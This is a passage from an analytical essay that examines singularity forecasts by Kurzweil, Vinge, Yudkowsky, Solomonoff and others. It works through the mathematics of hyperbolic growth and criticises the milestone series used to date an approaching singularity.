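The distinction matters because Bess's halving intervals would add up to 28 years, after which progress would become infinite, while Kurzweil's doubling never becomes infinite. He has always acknowledged this, and wrote in 2001 that growth rates would "remain finite, albeit extraordinarily large". Even his double exponential for computing stays finite. In the formula he fitted to the 49 machines, the doubling time falls from about fourteen months in 2000 to eight in 2045 and four in 2100, but never reaches zero.

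He has nevertheless described the curve as if some part of it were special. In 2005 he wrote that technology was beginning to reach the "knee of the curve", where exponential growth becomes noticeable and then explosive. An exponential has no knee, and the apparent bend moves when the chart's scale changes. After the writer Kevin Kelly made a similar criticism of the book, Kurzweil (2006) agreed in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* that an exponential "looks the same everywhere" and that the singularity is not a discrete event.

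He argued in his defense that growth by the same factor can have different effects at different times. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 computers to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later, the same three doublings took the network from 10 million to 80 million and changed daily life. This is a good answer, but it means the date can't come from the shape of the curve, because somebody has to decide how much growth counts as transformation.

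Kurzweil's questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near* are frank about this: "I set the date for the Singularity," he writes, "as 2045." In that year, he predicts, the world will create nonbiological intelligence a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence today. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation from the book:

1. All living human brains together perform about 10²⁶ calculations per second.
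2. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world will spend about $10¹² a year on computing.
3. Each year's new computers will then add at least 10²⁶ calculations per second, as much as all of humanity.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so a year's new computers will add 10³⁵, or a billion times as much as humanity.

Kurzweil thought the expansion of intelligence in the early 2030s would not yet be profound enough to count as the singularity. AI Impacts objects that he does not explain why a billionfold excess is the right threshold. A world that adds as much computing capacity every year as all human brains combined might already be in upheaval.

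The timing is also a problem. A billionfold increase takes about thirty doublings. To fit them between the early 2030s and 2045, computing would have to double about every five months. Even starting from the top of Kurzweil's range for the early 2030s, a thousand times all human brains, it would have to double about every eight months. At the sixteen months he reported in 2024, thirty doublings take forty years. Higher spending could make up some of the difference, but the 2045 date depends on the second feedback, which has not appeared in computing since 2005.

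### The 2029 forecast

Kurzweil has a separate forecast for human-level machines. Since 1999 he has predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. In this test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, judges exchange written messages with people and a machine and try to identify the machine. Kurzweil has a bet on the outcome with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, under stricter rules than usual.

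For many years, Kurzweil's date of 2029 looked rash. In a 2018 survey he cites, AI experts expected human-level machine intelligence around 2060. By May 2022, the consensus on the forecasting site Metaculus had moved to 2029, and it later moved as early as 2026. Kurzweil noted that this put him among the slower forecasters. His deadline is still three years away. He also expected that a machine able to pass the Turing test would be far better than the best humans in most fields and would have to hide this from the judges. The strongest systems in 2026 have uneven abilities of this kind.

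He was less successful at predicting how it would happen. In 2001 he thought the most compelling route was to scan the brain, eventually with robots the size of blood cells, and copy its design. In 2005 he expected this work to produce effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. Nobody has such a model of the whole brain. The AI systems that led people to shorten their forecasts learned mostly from enormous amounts of text. Kurzweil had also mentioned that possibility in 2001, when he wrote that computers would learn to read in the 2010s and could then read all the world's literature.

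Kurzweil's emphasis on hardware has held up better than his account of the software. Neural networks with many layers were an old idea that became practical only once computing was much cheaper. He estimates that the computing power a dollar bought increased by a factor of about 2.8 billion between 1969 and 2016.

### What changed by 2024

Kurzweil has kept the dates 2029 and 2045 but changed what he predicts for 2045. In 2005 he measured the event by how much machine intelligence would be created in one year, compared with the intelligence of all humanity. By 2017 he measured it by the growth of people's own minds. Galeon and Reedy (2017), in *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045*, quote him as saying that humans will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with AI. In the 2024 book, the increase is "many millions-fold", and people achieve it by connecting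 the upper layers of the brain to computers in the cloud.

These are different quantities, so the change from a billion to millions doesn't simply lower the claim. But a factor of a thousand is about ten doublings, or thirteen years at the current pace, and a forecaster who can move the threshold that far can keep almost any predicted date.

Kurzweil has also narrowed the law. In 2001 he applied it to all of technology and to "any true evolutionary process". In 2024 he stated that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. This version is easier to defend, and it leaves open how much of life will improve at the same rate.

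### Kurzweil and Vinge

Vinge and Kurzweil both expected superhuman intelligence in the first half of this century. Vinge thought it would cause the singularity by breaking with everything that came before, whereas Kurzweil thought it would be a product of acceleration already under way. Kurzweil accepted that unaided humans would eventually be too slow to keep progress accelerating, and wrote that the move to nonbiological intelligence "will enable the trend to continue". He expected a transition spread over years, known in the field as a soft takeoff, while Vinge thought a very sudden one most likely.

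One passage in Kurzweil sounds more like Vinge. He imagines a thousand scientists who are each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and think a thousand times faster, so that one year is like a millennium to them. They improve themselves until both figures reach a million, and then make a century's progress in an hour. This calculation includes only their speed, since a million hours is about 114 years, and leaves out their greater intelligence. Yudkowsky's objection also applies here, since minds like these would hardly leave progress on its old curve.

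Vinge and Kurzweil also disagreed about whether anyone could predict what would follow the singularity. Vinge first said that nobody could. Kurzweil thought it was difficult but not impossible. He compared the singularity to the edge of a black hole, which no one can see past, though physicists can still reason about what is inside. Both later softened their positions. By 1998 Vinge was saying only that progress would be harder to understand, and Kurzweil wrote in 2024 that "we cannot say with confidence what life will be like" afterward. In an interview carried by the NZ Herald, he said "we can't anticipate" what a mind thousands or millions of times more powerful than the brain will do.

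Kurzweil and Vinge disagreed most sharply about whether the result would still be human. Vinge opened his 1993 essay by predicting that the human era would end. Kurzweil wrote that "future machines will be human, even if they are not biological", because they would grow out of a civilization that already combines people and machines. Asked what would remain human, he answered that humans are the species that tries to go beyond its limits.

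This is partly a choice of words. By that definition, almost any ambitious descendant of humanity is human, however strange. Vinge would call the same beings posthuman, though he and Kurzweil could agree on every fact about them. But how people who decline to change would be treated is a question of fact. Kurzweil expected the machines to look after these people as devoted servants, using only a trivial part of the machines' powers. Vinge feared that humanity might die out. Kurzweil was optimistic mainly because he thought the new intelligence would respect its biological origins, a hope that does not follow from his law.

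Merging with machines does not clearly separate Kurzweil from Vinge, who had long favored amplifying human intelligence. In WNYC's *Will Computers Take Over the World?*, Vinge suggested that people think of computers as amplifications of their own minds.

### What is a year of progress?

The 20,000-year figure counts years of progress, but nobody has defined a year of progress in a way that would let two people measure it and agree. Computer speed, by contrast, is measured in calculations per second. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil admits that the paradigm shift rate is "harder to measure" than computing. His main evidence for that rate was a set of charts of major events in the history of life and technology.

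Princeton CITP's *How Much Progress?* points out that the claimed doubling every decade is growth of about 7 percent a year. If progress had always grown at that rate, the world would have made as much progress between 1992 and 2002 as in the million years before.

Kurzweil could reply that the doubling used to be slower, since he thought the acceleration was itself accelerating. But his figures for recent history are nearly as strange. He equated the twentieth century's progress with twenty years at the pace of 2000, which is the result if the rate doubles every decade and each decade is counted at the rate reached by its end. By the same count, the century's first two decades come to about three weeks. Kurzweil also said that those two decades saw more progress than the whole nineteenth century. It follows that the nineteenth century's progress, including the railway, the telegraph, anesthesia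 and electric light, amounted to less than three weeks at the pace of 2000.

A discussion on Econlib (2005) tried measuring progress by productivity. If productivity had grown by 3.5 percent a year in the decade to 2005, doubling that rate every decade would give 7 percent a year in the decade to 2015 and 14 percent in the decade to 2025. Actual growth in the United States was far below both figures.

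In *Singular Simplicity* (2008), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann denied that technology had accelerated at all. His grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, airplanes, antibiotics, nuclear power and the computer. Over those years child mortality in industrialized countries fell by 80 percent. Nordmann, who was born in 1956, thought he had seen much less change, apart from computing and the birth-control pill.

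His list is no more objective than Kurzweil's charts, because he also chose what to include. The mortality figure is a real measurement, but it favors the grandmother, because after the 80 percent fall she saw, even eliminating all remaining child deaths would save fewer lives per thousand births than that fall did.

Nordmann is more convincing when he says that Kurzweil's followers take a law about chips and apply it to everything else. A small device that analyzes a drop of blood may produce far more data, he argues, but doctors already have more than they can use, and better treatment depends on slower advances in biology. The cost of reading a human genome has since provided a good example. Kurzweil reports that it has fallen by about 99.997 percent, a factor of roughly 33,000, but medicine has benefited by far less than that.

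Kurzweil replied that the distinction would disappear. He argued in 2005 that information technology "will ultimately underlie everything of value". Biology would come down to reprogramming genes, and manufacturing to downloading designs for machines that assemble products molecule by molecule. He also answered the objection that invention is unpredictable by comparing technology to a gas. Nobody can predict the path of one molecule, but the gas as a whole behaves very regularly.

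The analogy suits the price of computing, which many companies reduce in many ways. It can't show whether medicine and manufacturing will follow the same curve, and so far they have not. At a conference in 2003, James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years there would be drugs that let people eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil, citing an experiment in mice, predicted such drugs in five to ten years. More than twenty years later, the successful weight-loss drugs work largely by making people want less food. Kurzweil also expected molecular manufacturing of almost any product in the 2020s, which have three years left.

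## When do ever shorter intervals end at a fixed date?

Kurzweil had to choose 2045 himself because exponential growth has no special date. But if the intervals between advances shrink quickly enough, infinitely many of them fit into a finite time, and school algebra is enough to calculate the date when they end.

### Adding up the intervals

Suppose the first interval lasts *T* years and each later one is a fixed fraction *r* of the one before, with *r* less than 1. The total is

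*S* = *T* + *rT* + *r*²*T* + *r*³*T* + ...

Multiplying both sides by *r* gives

*rS* = *rT* + *r*²*T* + *r*³*T* + ...

The second line is the first line without its opening term. So *S* − *rS* = *T*, and therefore

*S* = *T* / (1 − *r*).

If each interval is half the last, the total is twice the first interval. If each is nine-tenths of the last, the total is ten times the first. The total is finite for any fixed fraction below 1, so the intervals end at a fixed date. That date doesn't depend on whether the intervals are measured in years or months, as it does with Henry Adams's square roots.

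Sandberg gives an example from the astronomer Gerald Hawkins, who dated a series of "mindsteps", or fundamental changes in human thinking. In Hawkins's formula the first gap is 24,512 years and each later gap is a quarter of the one before: 6,128 years, 1,532, 383, about 96, and so on. The gaps add up to 24,512 / (1 − ¼), or about 32,683 years. Starting from the first mindstep, around 30,600 BC, the series ends in 2053. Sandberg points out that Hawkins had only five data points.

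Intervals can keep shrinking without ending at a fixed date. Intervals of 1 year, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink toward zero, but their total grows without limit. It passes ten years at the 12,367th interval and eventually passes any number of years. This happens because each interval is a larger fraction of the one before (½, then ⅔, then ¾). The intervals on Kurzweil's curve shrink in nearly the same way.

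### Machines that speed up their own designers

In 1996 Yudkowsky, then a teenager, applied the halving series to computers. Yudkowsky (1996), in *Nanotechnology*, an email introducing the singularity to a stranger, began with the rule that computers double in power every eighteen months. He then changed the rule to eighteen *subjective* months, meaning months as the designers experience them. Once computers do the designing, each doubling in their speed halves the time to the next:

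- at human speed, the first doubling takes 18 months;
- at twice human speed, the next takes 9 months;
- at four times human speed, the next takes 4.5 months.

The doubling times add up to 18 / (1 − ½) = 36 months, so computing power goes to infinity three years after computers match human researchers. In the machines' subjective time there would be no acceleration, because every doubling would still take eighteen months. An infinite amount of subjective time would therefore pass before the outside world's three years were up.

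He also predicted that the singularity would arrive in about 2025. He put the human brain at 10¹⁷ operations per second and the computers of 1996 at 10¹². Closing that gap would take 16 to 17 doublings, or about 25 years, and the singularity would follow three years later. The largest supercomputers had passed 10¹⁷ operations per second by 2018, but this did not produce a machine that could take over the research.

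In the same email, Yudkowsky called these arguments "totally implausible". A year later, he explained that he had carried the standard calculation past human-level AI because human-level AI excited him but didn't seem like a conclusion. By 1998, he was describing the scenario as an illustration of positive feedback. He wrote that he had no justification for continuing the eighteen-month doubling forever or for assuming that AIs would have exactly the abilities of human engineers.

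### Solomonoff's infinity point

The AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had made a fuller calculation eleven years before. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, considered money as well as speed. He let *c* be the size of the computer science community, counting both people and machines of equal ability, and set it to 1 at the start. He let *x* be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and *R* the rate of spending on AI. Then

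d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*

The first equation means that the community grows as fast as money can buy new machine members. According to the second, computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the number of researchers working on it. At the time, computing power per dollar doubled about every four years, which makes *A* equal to (ln 2)/4, or 0.1733. Together the equations give

d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*.

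Because of the *c*² term, a community ten times as large grows about a hundred times as fast, and *c* reaches infinity in a finite time, at what Solomonoff called the "infinity point". If a year's spending at the starting price would buy machines equal to the whole human community (*R* = 1), he put that point 4.62 years away. With a tenth of the spending it was 11.11 years away, and with a hundredth it was 21.51 years away, less than five times as long as with the full amount. An exact solution gives slightly shorter times of about 4.5, 11.0 and 21.4 years.

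In the middle case, the community takes almost ten years to reach ten times its original size, about one more year to reach a hundred times, and another six weeks to become infinite. Someone watching the first several years would see brisk growth but little sign of how sharply it would later accelerate.

Solomonoff expected the period leading to the infinity point to start in 2025, when ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain would cost $100 million. With spending of $10 million a year, the infinity point would follow about eleven years later, around 2036. He thought a hundredfold increase very likely, though he did not expect an infinite community. To illustrate such an increase, he listed a century of advances, including relativity, cars, airplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers, and asked readers to imagine them all arriving in one year.

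### One equation with three outcomes

A single equation covers the patterns described so far:

d*x*/d*t* = *k* · *x*^(1+*a*)

Here *x* is whatever is growing, d*x*/d*t* is how fast it grows, and *k* sets the initial pace. Dividing d*x*/d*t* by *x* gives the percentage growth rate, *k* · *x*^*a*. The exponent *a* determines whether this rate rises, stays the same or falls as *x* grows.

When *x* doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^*a*, so the next doubling takes 1/2^*a* times as long as the last. This ratio is the fixed fraction *r* of the geometric sum. If *a* is positive, the doubling times shrink by a constant proportion and add up to a finite total. If *a* is zero, the doubling times are equal and growth is exponential. If *a* is negative, each doubling takes longer than the one before.

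Finding the date takes one step of calculus. Instead of following *x*, follow 1/*x*^*a*. Its rate of change is

−*a* · *x*^(−*a*−1) · d*x*/d*t* = −*a* · *x*^(−*a*−1) · *k* · *x*^(1+*a*) = −*ak*.

All the powers of *x* cancel, so 1/*x*^*a* changes by the same amount every year. If *x* starts at *x*₀, then

1/*x*^*a* = 1/*x*₀^*a* − *akt*.

For positive *a*, the right-hand side is a straight line sloping down to zero. A fraction with 1 on top gets to zero only if the bottom becomes infinite, so *x* reaches infinity when the line meets zero, at

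*t* = 1/(*a* · *k* · *x*₀^*a*).

This is hyperbolic growth. The table compares three cases that all start at *x*₀ = 1 and initially grow by 10 percent a year (*k* = 0.1).

| | *a* = −0.5 | *a* = 0 | *a* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 8.3 years | 6.9 years | 5.9 years |
| Second doubling | 11.7 years | 6.9 years | 4.1 years |
| Third doubling | 16.6 years | 6.9 years | 2.9 years |
| Fourth doubling | 23.4 years | 6.9 years | 2.1 years |
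| Size after 5 years | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Size after 19 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| Reaches infinity | never | never | after 20 years |

After five years the three are still close together, and an observer with imperfect data could easily confuse them. This matters because the date is very sensitive to *a*. With the same start, infinity is 100 years away for an exponent of 0.1 and 1,000 years away for an exponent of 0.01.

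Sandberg describes a paper in which the economists Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen try to settle the exponent by argument. They require that knowledge never become infinite at a future date and never start from nothing at a past one. Positive values of *a* break the first condition. Negative values break the second, as the left-hand curve in the table does by being at zero twenty years before the start. That leaves only *a* = 0, so growth must be exponential. Sandberg objects that a model doesn't have to hold for all time to be accurate now. He is right, since otherwise a rule about the infinite past would determine how quickly researchers make discoveries today.

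The border between growth that has a final date and growth that doesn't is finer than the table suggests. In an exchange with Vinge and Kurzweil that Sandberg summarizes, Hans Moravec tried growth rates that rise with the logarithm of *x*, which is much slower than any power. The doubling times then shrink roughly like 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, and because the sum of that series grows without limit, there is no final date. If the growth rate rises with the square of the logarithm, the doubling times shrink roughly like 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16. There is then a final date, because that series adds up to about 1.64.

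Kurzweil preferred the plain logarithm. He found a higher power hard to justify in theory, and remarked that the internet did not become twice as valuable to him when its users doubled. But Sandberg noticed that Kurzweil's model of computing stays finite only because it assumes spending grows independently of progress in computing. If better computers made the world richer, and a richer world spent more on computers, *a* would be positive and the model would reach infinity.

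### What the exponent means

An improvement makes researchers more capable, but it may also use up an easy idea and leave harder ones. The exponent reflects the balance between these effects. Suppose that designers work twice as fast after each doubling and the first doubling takes 18 months.

- If the next doubling needs the same amount of work, it takes half as long. This is Yudkowsky's case, with *a* = 1 and infinity after three years.
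- If it needs one and a half times the work, it takes three-quarters as long. The total is 18 / (1 − ¾) = 72 months, or six years.
- If it needs twice the work, it takes 18 months again, and growth is exponential.
- If it needs three times the work, it takes 27 months, and progress slows down even though the designers keep getting faster.

Hanson raised the possibility of such a slowdown in November 1996, in a message that Yudkowsky quoted. Yudkowsky replied that Moore's law, applied to its own designers, would outrun any task, no matter how its difficulty grew. This doesn't answer the objection, because holding the number of subjective months per doubling constant already assumes that no doubling is harder than the last.

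When Hanson returned to the argument in September 1998, Damien Sullivan (1998) replied that the feedback was already happening, since engineers could hardly have designed the latest chips without the previous ones. Sullivan saw no reason for the next step to be explosive rather than exponential.

Yudkowsky's later essay *Sustained Strong Recursion* examines the same loop by asking how much slower Intel's engineers would be if they had only the computers of 1998. He thought it would be badly wrong to expect their progress to fall to its 1998 pace. If so, design speeds up much less than the computers do, at least while people do most of the thinking, whereas the halving series needs the two speeds to rise together.

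More recent work applies the question to AI software. Forethought's *Will AI R and D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* compares how fast the software improves with how fast the research effort behind it has to grow. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) uses an equation with one number for the returns to extra research labor and another for how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the returns outweigh the growing difficulty, software quality becomes infinite at a date given by the formula above.

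### The time around the loop

Even if one improvement leads to a larger one, the intervals between improvements won't necessarily shrink toward a fixed date. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) illustrates returns on intelligence with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction dies out if *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces, is below 1, and grows if *k* is above 1. Yudkowsky used the same division for AI, with an "intelligence fizzle" below 1, an "intelligence combustion" slightly above 1 and an explosion far above 1.

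In Fermi's reactor, each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the last (*k* = 1.0006), and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. It grew so slowly because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge after a delay. Without that delay, the same *k* would have doubled the number every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. Growth is exponential in both cases because the time per generation stays constant.

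The same holds for Good's intelligence explosion. If each generation of machines is 10 percent more intelligent than the last and takes two years to design, intelligence doubles about every fourteen and a half years, with no final date. Chalmers gets a final date by adding a speed explosion. If each machine is also twice as fast as the last, the designs take two years, then one, then six months, and so on, so infinitely many generations fit into four years. After ten generations, the machines are 2.6 times as intelligent as at the start and 1,024 times as fast, and less than a day and a half remains. The shrinking design time produces the final date, and intelligence becomes infinite only because infinitely many generations come before it.

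The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) generalises this point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which shows that growth cannot become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time, the time to go once around the feedback loop, rapidly approaches zero. A quantity that starts at 2 and squares itself every year grows to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, and has 309 digits after ten years, but it is finite in every year. By contrast, a quantity that gains only 1 each time becomes infinite after two years if the first gain takes a year and each later gain takes half as long as the one before.

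Growth by repeated squaring is faster than exponential but has no final date. Ord considers this class of growth important and neglected. The hyperbolic equation excludes it by assuming that every gain in *x* immediately raises the growth rate, with no time needed to build or install anything. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of AI systems that improve themselves, likewise warns that a larger gain in one generation need not shorten the next. It lists limited computing power and the increasing resources needed to check each improvement among the factors that could slow progress.

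### Why the infinite point never arrives

Real generation times can't shrink to zero. In Yudkowsky's example, twenty doublings leave about 90 seconds before the infinite point, and the machines would have to design, manufacture and install the next processors in the first 45 seconds. After fifty doublings, the next would have to take 42 billionths of a second. Light travels less than 13 meters in that time, so a signal could not cross a large data center before the doubling had to be finished. Experiments would impose delays much earlier.

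A fixed delay in each doubling keeps the machines' speed from becoming infinite, but the change may still cause upheaval. Suppose that 15 of the original 18 months are thinking, which speeds up, and three are manufacturing, which doesn't. The successive doublings take 18 months, then 10.5, then 6.75, and approach three months each. The thinking never totals more than 30 months, but the manufacturing time keeps accumulating. After three years, when their speed would have become infinite without the delay, the machines are about eight times as fast as at the start. After five years they are about a thousand times as fast, and growth from then on is very nearly exponential.

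Physics sets further limits. Sandberg notes that even a civilization expanding at the speed of light reaches a volume that grows only with the cube of time, so growth that depends on material resources must eventually become slower than exponential. Knowledge needs less material, but a one-kilogram object a meter across can hold at most about 10⁴³ bits. If it held a terabyte today and its memory doubled on Yudkowsky's schedule, it would reach that limit after about a hundred doublings, a tiny fraction of a second before the three years ended. Chalmers adds that most feedback loops in nature stop for lack of resources such as energy. He still expects foreseeable energy supplies to last for many generations of machines, and doubts that human thinking is near the physical limits.

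If growth is following a hyperbolic curve, the formula is still useful because it gives a date before which at least one of its assumptions must fail. Solomonoff said this about his own infinity point, and the assumption he trusted least was that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. Sandberg compares such infinities with those in theories of gravity, which show where a theory stops applying but are no reason to reject it elsewhere. He thinks a growth model should be judged mainly by how well it fits the past and present.

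He also quotes Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who go further and take a mathematical singularity as the sign of an abrupt "change of regime". The equation gives no reason to expect the change to be abrupt, since growth could depart from the curve gradually, years before the date, and settle at an ordinary pace.

Sandberg describes a model of cities that shows one way the assumptions can fail. Luís Bettencourt and colleagues found that larger cities produce more wealth and innovation per person, which makes *a* positive. Their equation leads to infinite growth if resources last. They expected resources to run short first, after which the city would shrink and eventually collapse unless some innovation raised the limit. The larger the city at the start of each cycle, the sooner it needs the next innovation. The shrinking intervals in this model are the times within which innovations must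 arrive, and the model does not guarantee that they will.

The date also doesn't show how much will change before the assumptions fail. In the table's hyperbolic case, they have to fail within twenty years. If they fail after ten years, the quantity will have grown fourfold, which a society might absorb without much trouble. If they fail after nineteen, it will have grown 400-fold.

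## Do the milestones of the past come at ever shorter intervals?

The most direct way to test whether history follows a formula with a final date is to use a milestone series, a dated list of major events in the history of life and civilization. The compiler plots the gap between each event and the next against how long ago the earlier event took place. Both axes are logarithmic, so each equal step multiplies the value by ten. On an ordinary scale, a one-meter-wide chart of four billion years would squeeze all of recorded history into about a thousandth of a millimeter.

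In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, the physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2002) collected thirteen lists of milestones. In one, from the American Museum of Natural History, apes appear 16 million years ago and the first upright human ancestors 3.9 million years ago, a gap of 12.1 million years. Writing appears 6,300 years ago and the pyramids 4,600 years ago, a gap of 1,700 years. If the gaps shrink in proportion to the age of the events, a plot of gap against age forms a straight diagonal line. Each gap is then a fixed fraction of the one before, so the milestones converge on a final date.

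### The main series

The best-known chart is in Kurzweil's 2005 book. It combines fifteen lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and the points scatter around a diagonal line. Kurzweil had described the same pattern in 2001. The first steps of life took billions of years, and *Homo sapiens* developed over hundreds of thousands. By AD 1000 a major technical shift took only a century or two. Modis (2024) points out in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* that Kurzweil's charts present the data behind Modis's own series, so the two are not separate evidence.

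Modis had pooled 302 dates from his thirteen lists and grouped them into 28 "canonical" milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dated to 1995. He then defined a milestone's importance as

importance = complexity added × time until the next milestone.

Because he treated all 28 milestones as equally important, the complexity each one adds is 1 divided by the gap that follows it, and the calculation doesn't measure complexity directly.

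One of the two curves Modis fitted makes each jump in complexity about 2.13 times the last, so each gap between milestones is 47 percent of the one before. He called this exponential because he plotted it against milestone number. Plotted against the date, the curve ends at a finite time. The next gaps would be 13.4, 6.3, 3.0 and 1.4 years, and all future milestones would arrive in less than 26 years.

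The Russian physicist Alexander Panov published a list of twenty turning points in 2005, from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. He found that each phase was shorter than the last by a factor of 2.67, and calculated that the series would end in 2004.

In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, Korotayev (2018) fitted the same kind of curve to both lists. He turned each gap into a rate, *y*, in milestones per year, and let *x* be the number of years left before the final date. He then used a computer search to find the final date that gave the best fit.

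| Series | Events | Fitted result | Final date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modis, faster curve | 28 | each gap 47% of the last | before 2026 |
| Panov's own calculation | 20 | each phase 1/2.67 of the last | 2004 |
| Korotayev, on Modis's list | 27 | *y* = 2.054 / *x*^1.003 | 2029 |
| Korotayev, on Panov's list | 20 | *y* = 1.886 / *x*^1.01 | 2027 |

Both exponents are so close to 1 that Korotayev dropped them. For Modis's list this leaves

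*y* = 2.054 / (2029 − *t*),

where *t* is the year. Modis dates the industrial revolution to 1775, which is 254 years before 2029. The formula gives a rate of 2.054/254, or 0.0081 milestones a year, and therefore a gap of about 124 years. The next milestone on the list, modern physics and the automobile, comes 125 years later, in 1900.

On this hyperbolic curve, the rate doubles each time the remaining time halves. A doubling takes more than 500 years from the year 1000, 64 years from 1900, and 14.5 years from 2000. The points on Kurzweil's own chart don't fit his constant doubling every decade. Korotayev's *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025) reports that the hyperbola accounts for 99.9 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the rate, while an exponential curve accounts for only 28 percent.

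### A straight line from a steady history

A list of milestones can produce a fit of 99.9 percent without any acceleration. Suppose an equally important event has happened every ten years for more than ten thousand years. A compiler working in 2000 can't list a thousand events, so he picks those from 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 years ago and keeps doubling the age until he reaches 10,240 years. These events are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The table shows every second one.

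| Years before 2000 | Gap to the next event listed | Equally important events left out of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 5,120 years | 511 |
| 2,560 | 1,280 years | 127 |
| 640 | 320 years | 31 |
| 160 | 80 years | 7 |
| 40 | 20 years | 1 |

If a compiler in 2000 lists events so that every gap is half the age of the event, the rate is *y* = 2/*x*. The exponent is exactly 1, the fit is perfect, and the final date is 2000, the year of compilation. Korotayev's equation for Modis's list is almost the same, with 2.054 in place of 2. A compiler who used this rule in 1500 would have got a final date of 1500.

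*Mathematical modelling in Physics* (2025) sets up a similar model, in which events fall at geometrically shrinking distances from a chosen date, and compares it to numerology that "might be amusing but groundless". It adds that the same kind of model could describe the events an elderly person remembers from their life.

Some lists of events wouldn't produce a diagonal on the plot. If 27 events were spread evenly over ten billion years, they would be about 385 million years apart and lie on a flat line. But hardly anyone would accept that list as a history of the world, because it would leave out nearly everything people have done. In the version of Modis's list that Korotayev used, 22 of the 27 milestones fall within the last 385 million years. Anyone who wants both the first cells and the steam engine on a short list has to choose events spaced roughly like these.

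A close fit is also easier to get than it looks. In Modis's list, the gap after each milestone is between 34 and 75 percent of the time left until 2029. That range spans about a factor of two, which hardly shows on a chart covering more than eight powers of ten. Almost any list that stays within those limits would give a fit of 99 percent or better.

Modis's method pushes the result further in this direction. He sorted his 302 dates into periods that grow longer toward the past, chose their lengths so that each would contain one cluster of events, and counted each cluster as one milestone. He said the choice was not arbitrary, because the clusters had become obvious when he tried periods of different lengths. Even so, his method produces one milestone per logarithmic period, which is very nearly the rule used in the constructed example.

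### Who chooses the events?

Sagan's list shows how much the apparent pace of change depends on who chooses the milestones. He fitted the history of the universe into a single calendar year, in which one second stands for roughly 500 years. His list has eleven entries for the last 4,800 years, each 400 or 500 years after the one before, so it shows no acceleration in recorded history. Modis thought, probably rightly, that Sagan had simply reported what happened in each second of the calendar and that the even spacing was a distortion. But a different way of selecting events can also make history look as if it is speeding up.

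Modis's first attempt used 20 milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues, and critics objected that the choice might be biased. He responded by using the thirteen lists. They are not fully independent, because the thirteenth is his own and he acknowledges that the other twelve influenced it. He also scaled the lists so that each contributed the same total complexity over the same period, which makes them agree more closely on the chart.

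Modis needed his own list because the others neglected the twentieth century. Only Sagan's covered it, with a single entry. Modis's choices therefore largely determine the last few gaps, which matter most for any final date. Even an error of a few years matters there, and he dates the sequencing of the human genome to 1995, five years before scientists announced the first draft.

### Recent events in finer detail

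In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber lists a series of milestones and then explains why readers should distrust it. He places each milestone half as far from 2040 as the one before, counting in lifetimes of 80 years. Modern humans left Africa 512 lifetimes before 2040, agriculture began 128 before, and the first steam engines came four before. Each date has an error of about 10 percent.

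Schmidhuber then suggested that people may give equal space in memory to periods that double in length as they go further back. The events of two to four lifetimes ago would get about as much space as those of four to eight. History books written this way would produce the list in the constructed example. He imagined a historian in 1525 who noted printing in Europe around 1444, Columbus's voyage 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that, and concluded that history would converge around 1540.

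Modis raised the same objection himself in 2012, when he wrote that fading memory alone could explain the crowding of recent milestones. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would know what either had been. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) repeats this passage and replies that the very greatest events should survive in memory. He adds that his forecasts depend mainly on milestones since the Renaissance, a period too short for people to have forgotten any, and that people recognize most milestones at once, as they did with the internet and AI.

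The first reply is partly right, since agriculture and writing would be on almost anyone's list. But compilers can remember an old event and still divide it less finely than a recent one. One of Modis's 28 milestones combines the Cambrian explosion, the first vertebrates, the first trees, and the arrival of insects, amphibians and reptiles. Those changes took more than 200 million years, while the twentieth century alone has three milestones. A historian in the year 5000 might treat all three as parts of one scientific revolution, and the sharpest part of the acceleration would disappear.

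This also weakens the second reply, because compilers divide the events of the last century most finely. As for instant recognition, the latest version of the list, in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026), includes social media after all, as part of the AI milestone of 2023.

### Two lists that agree

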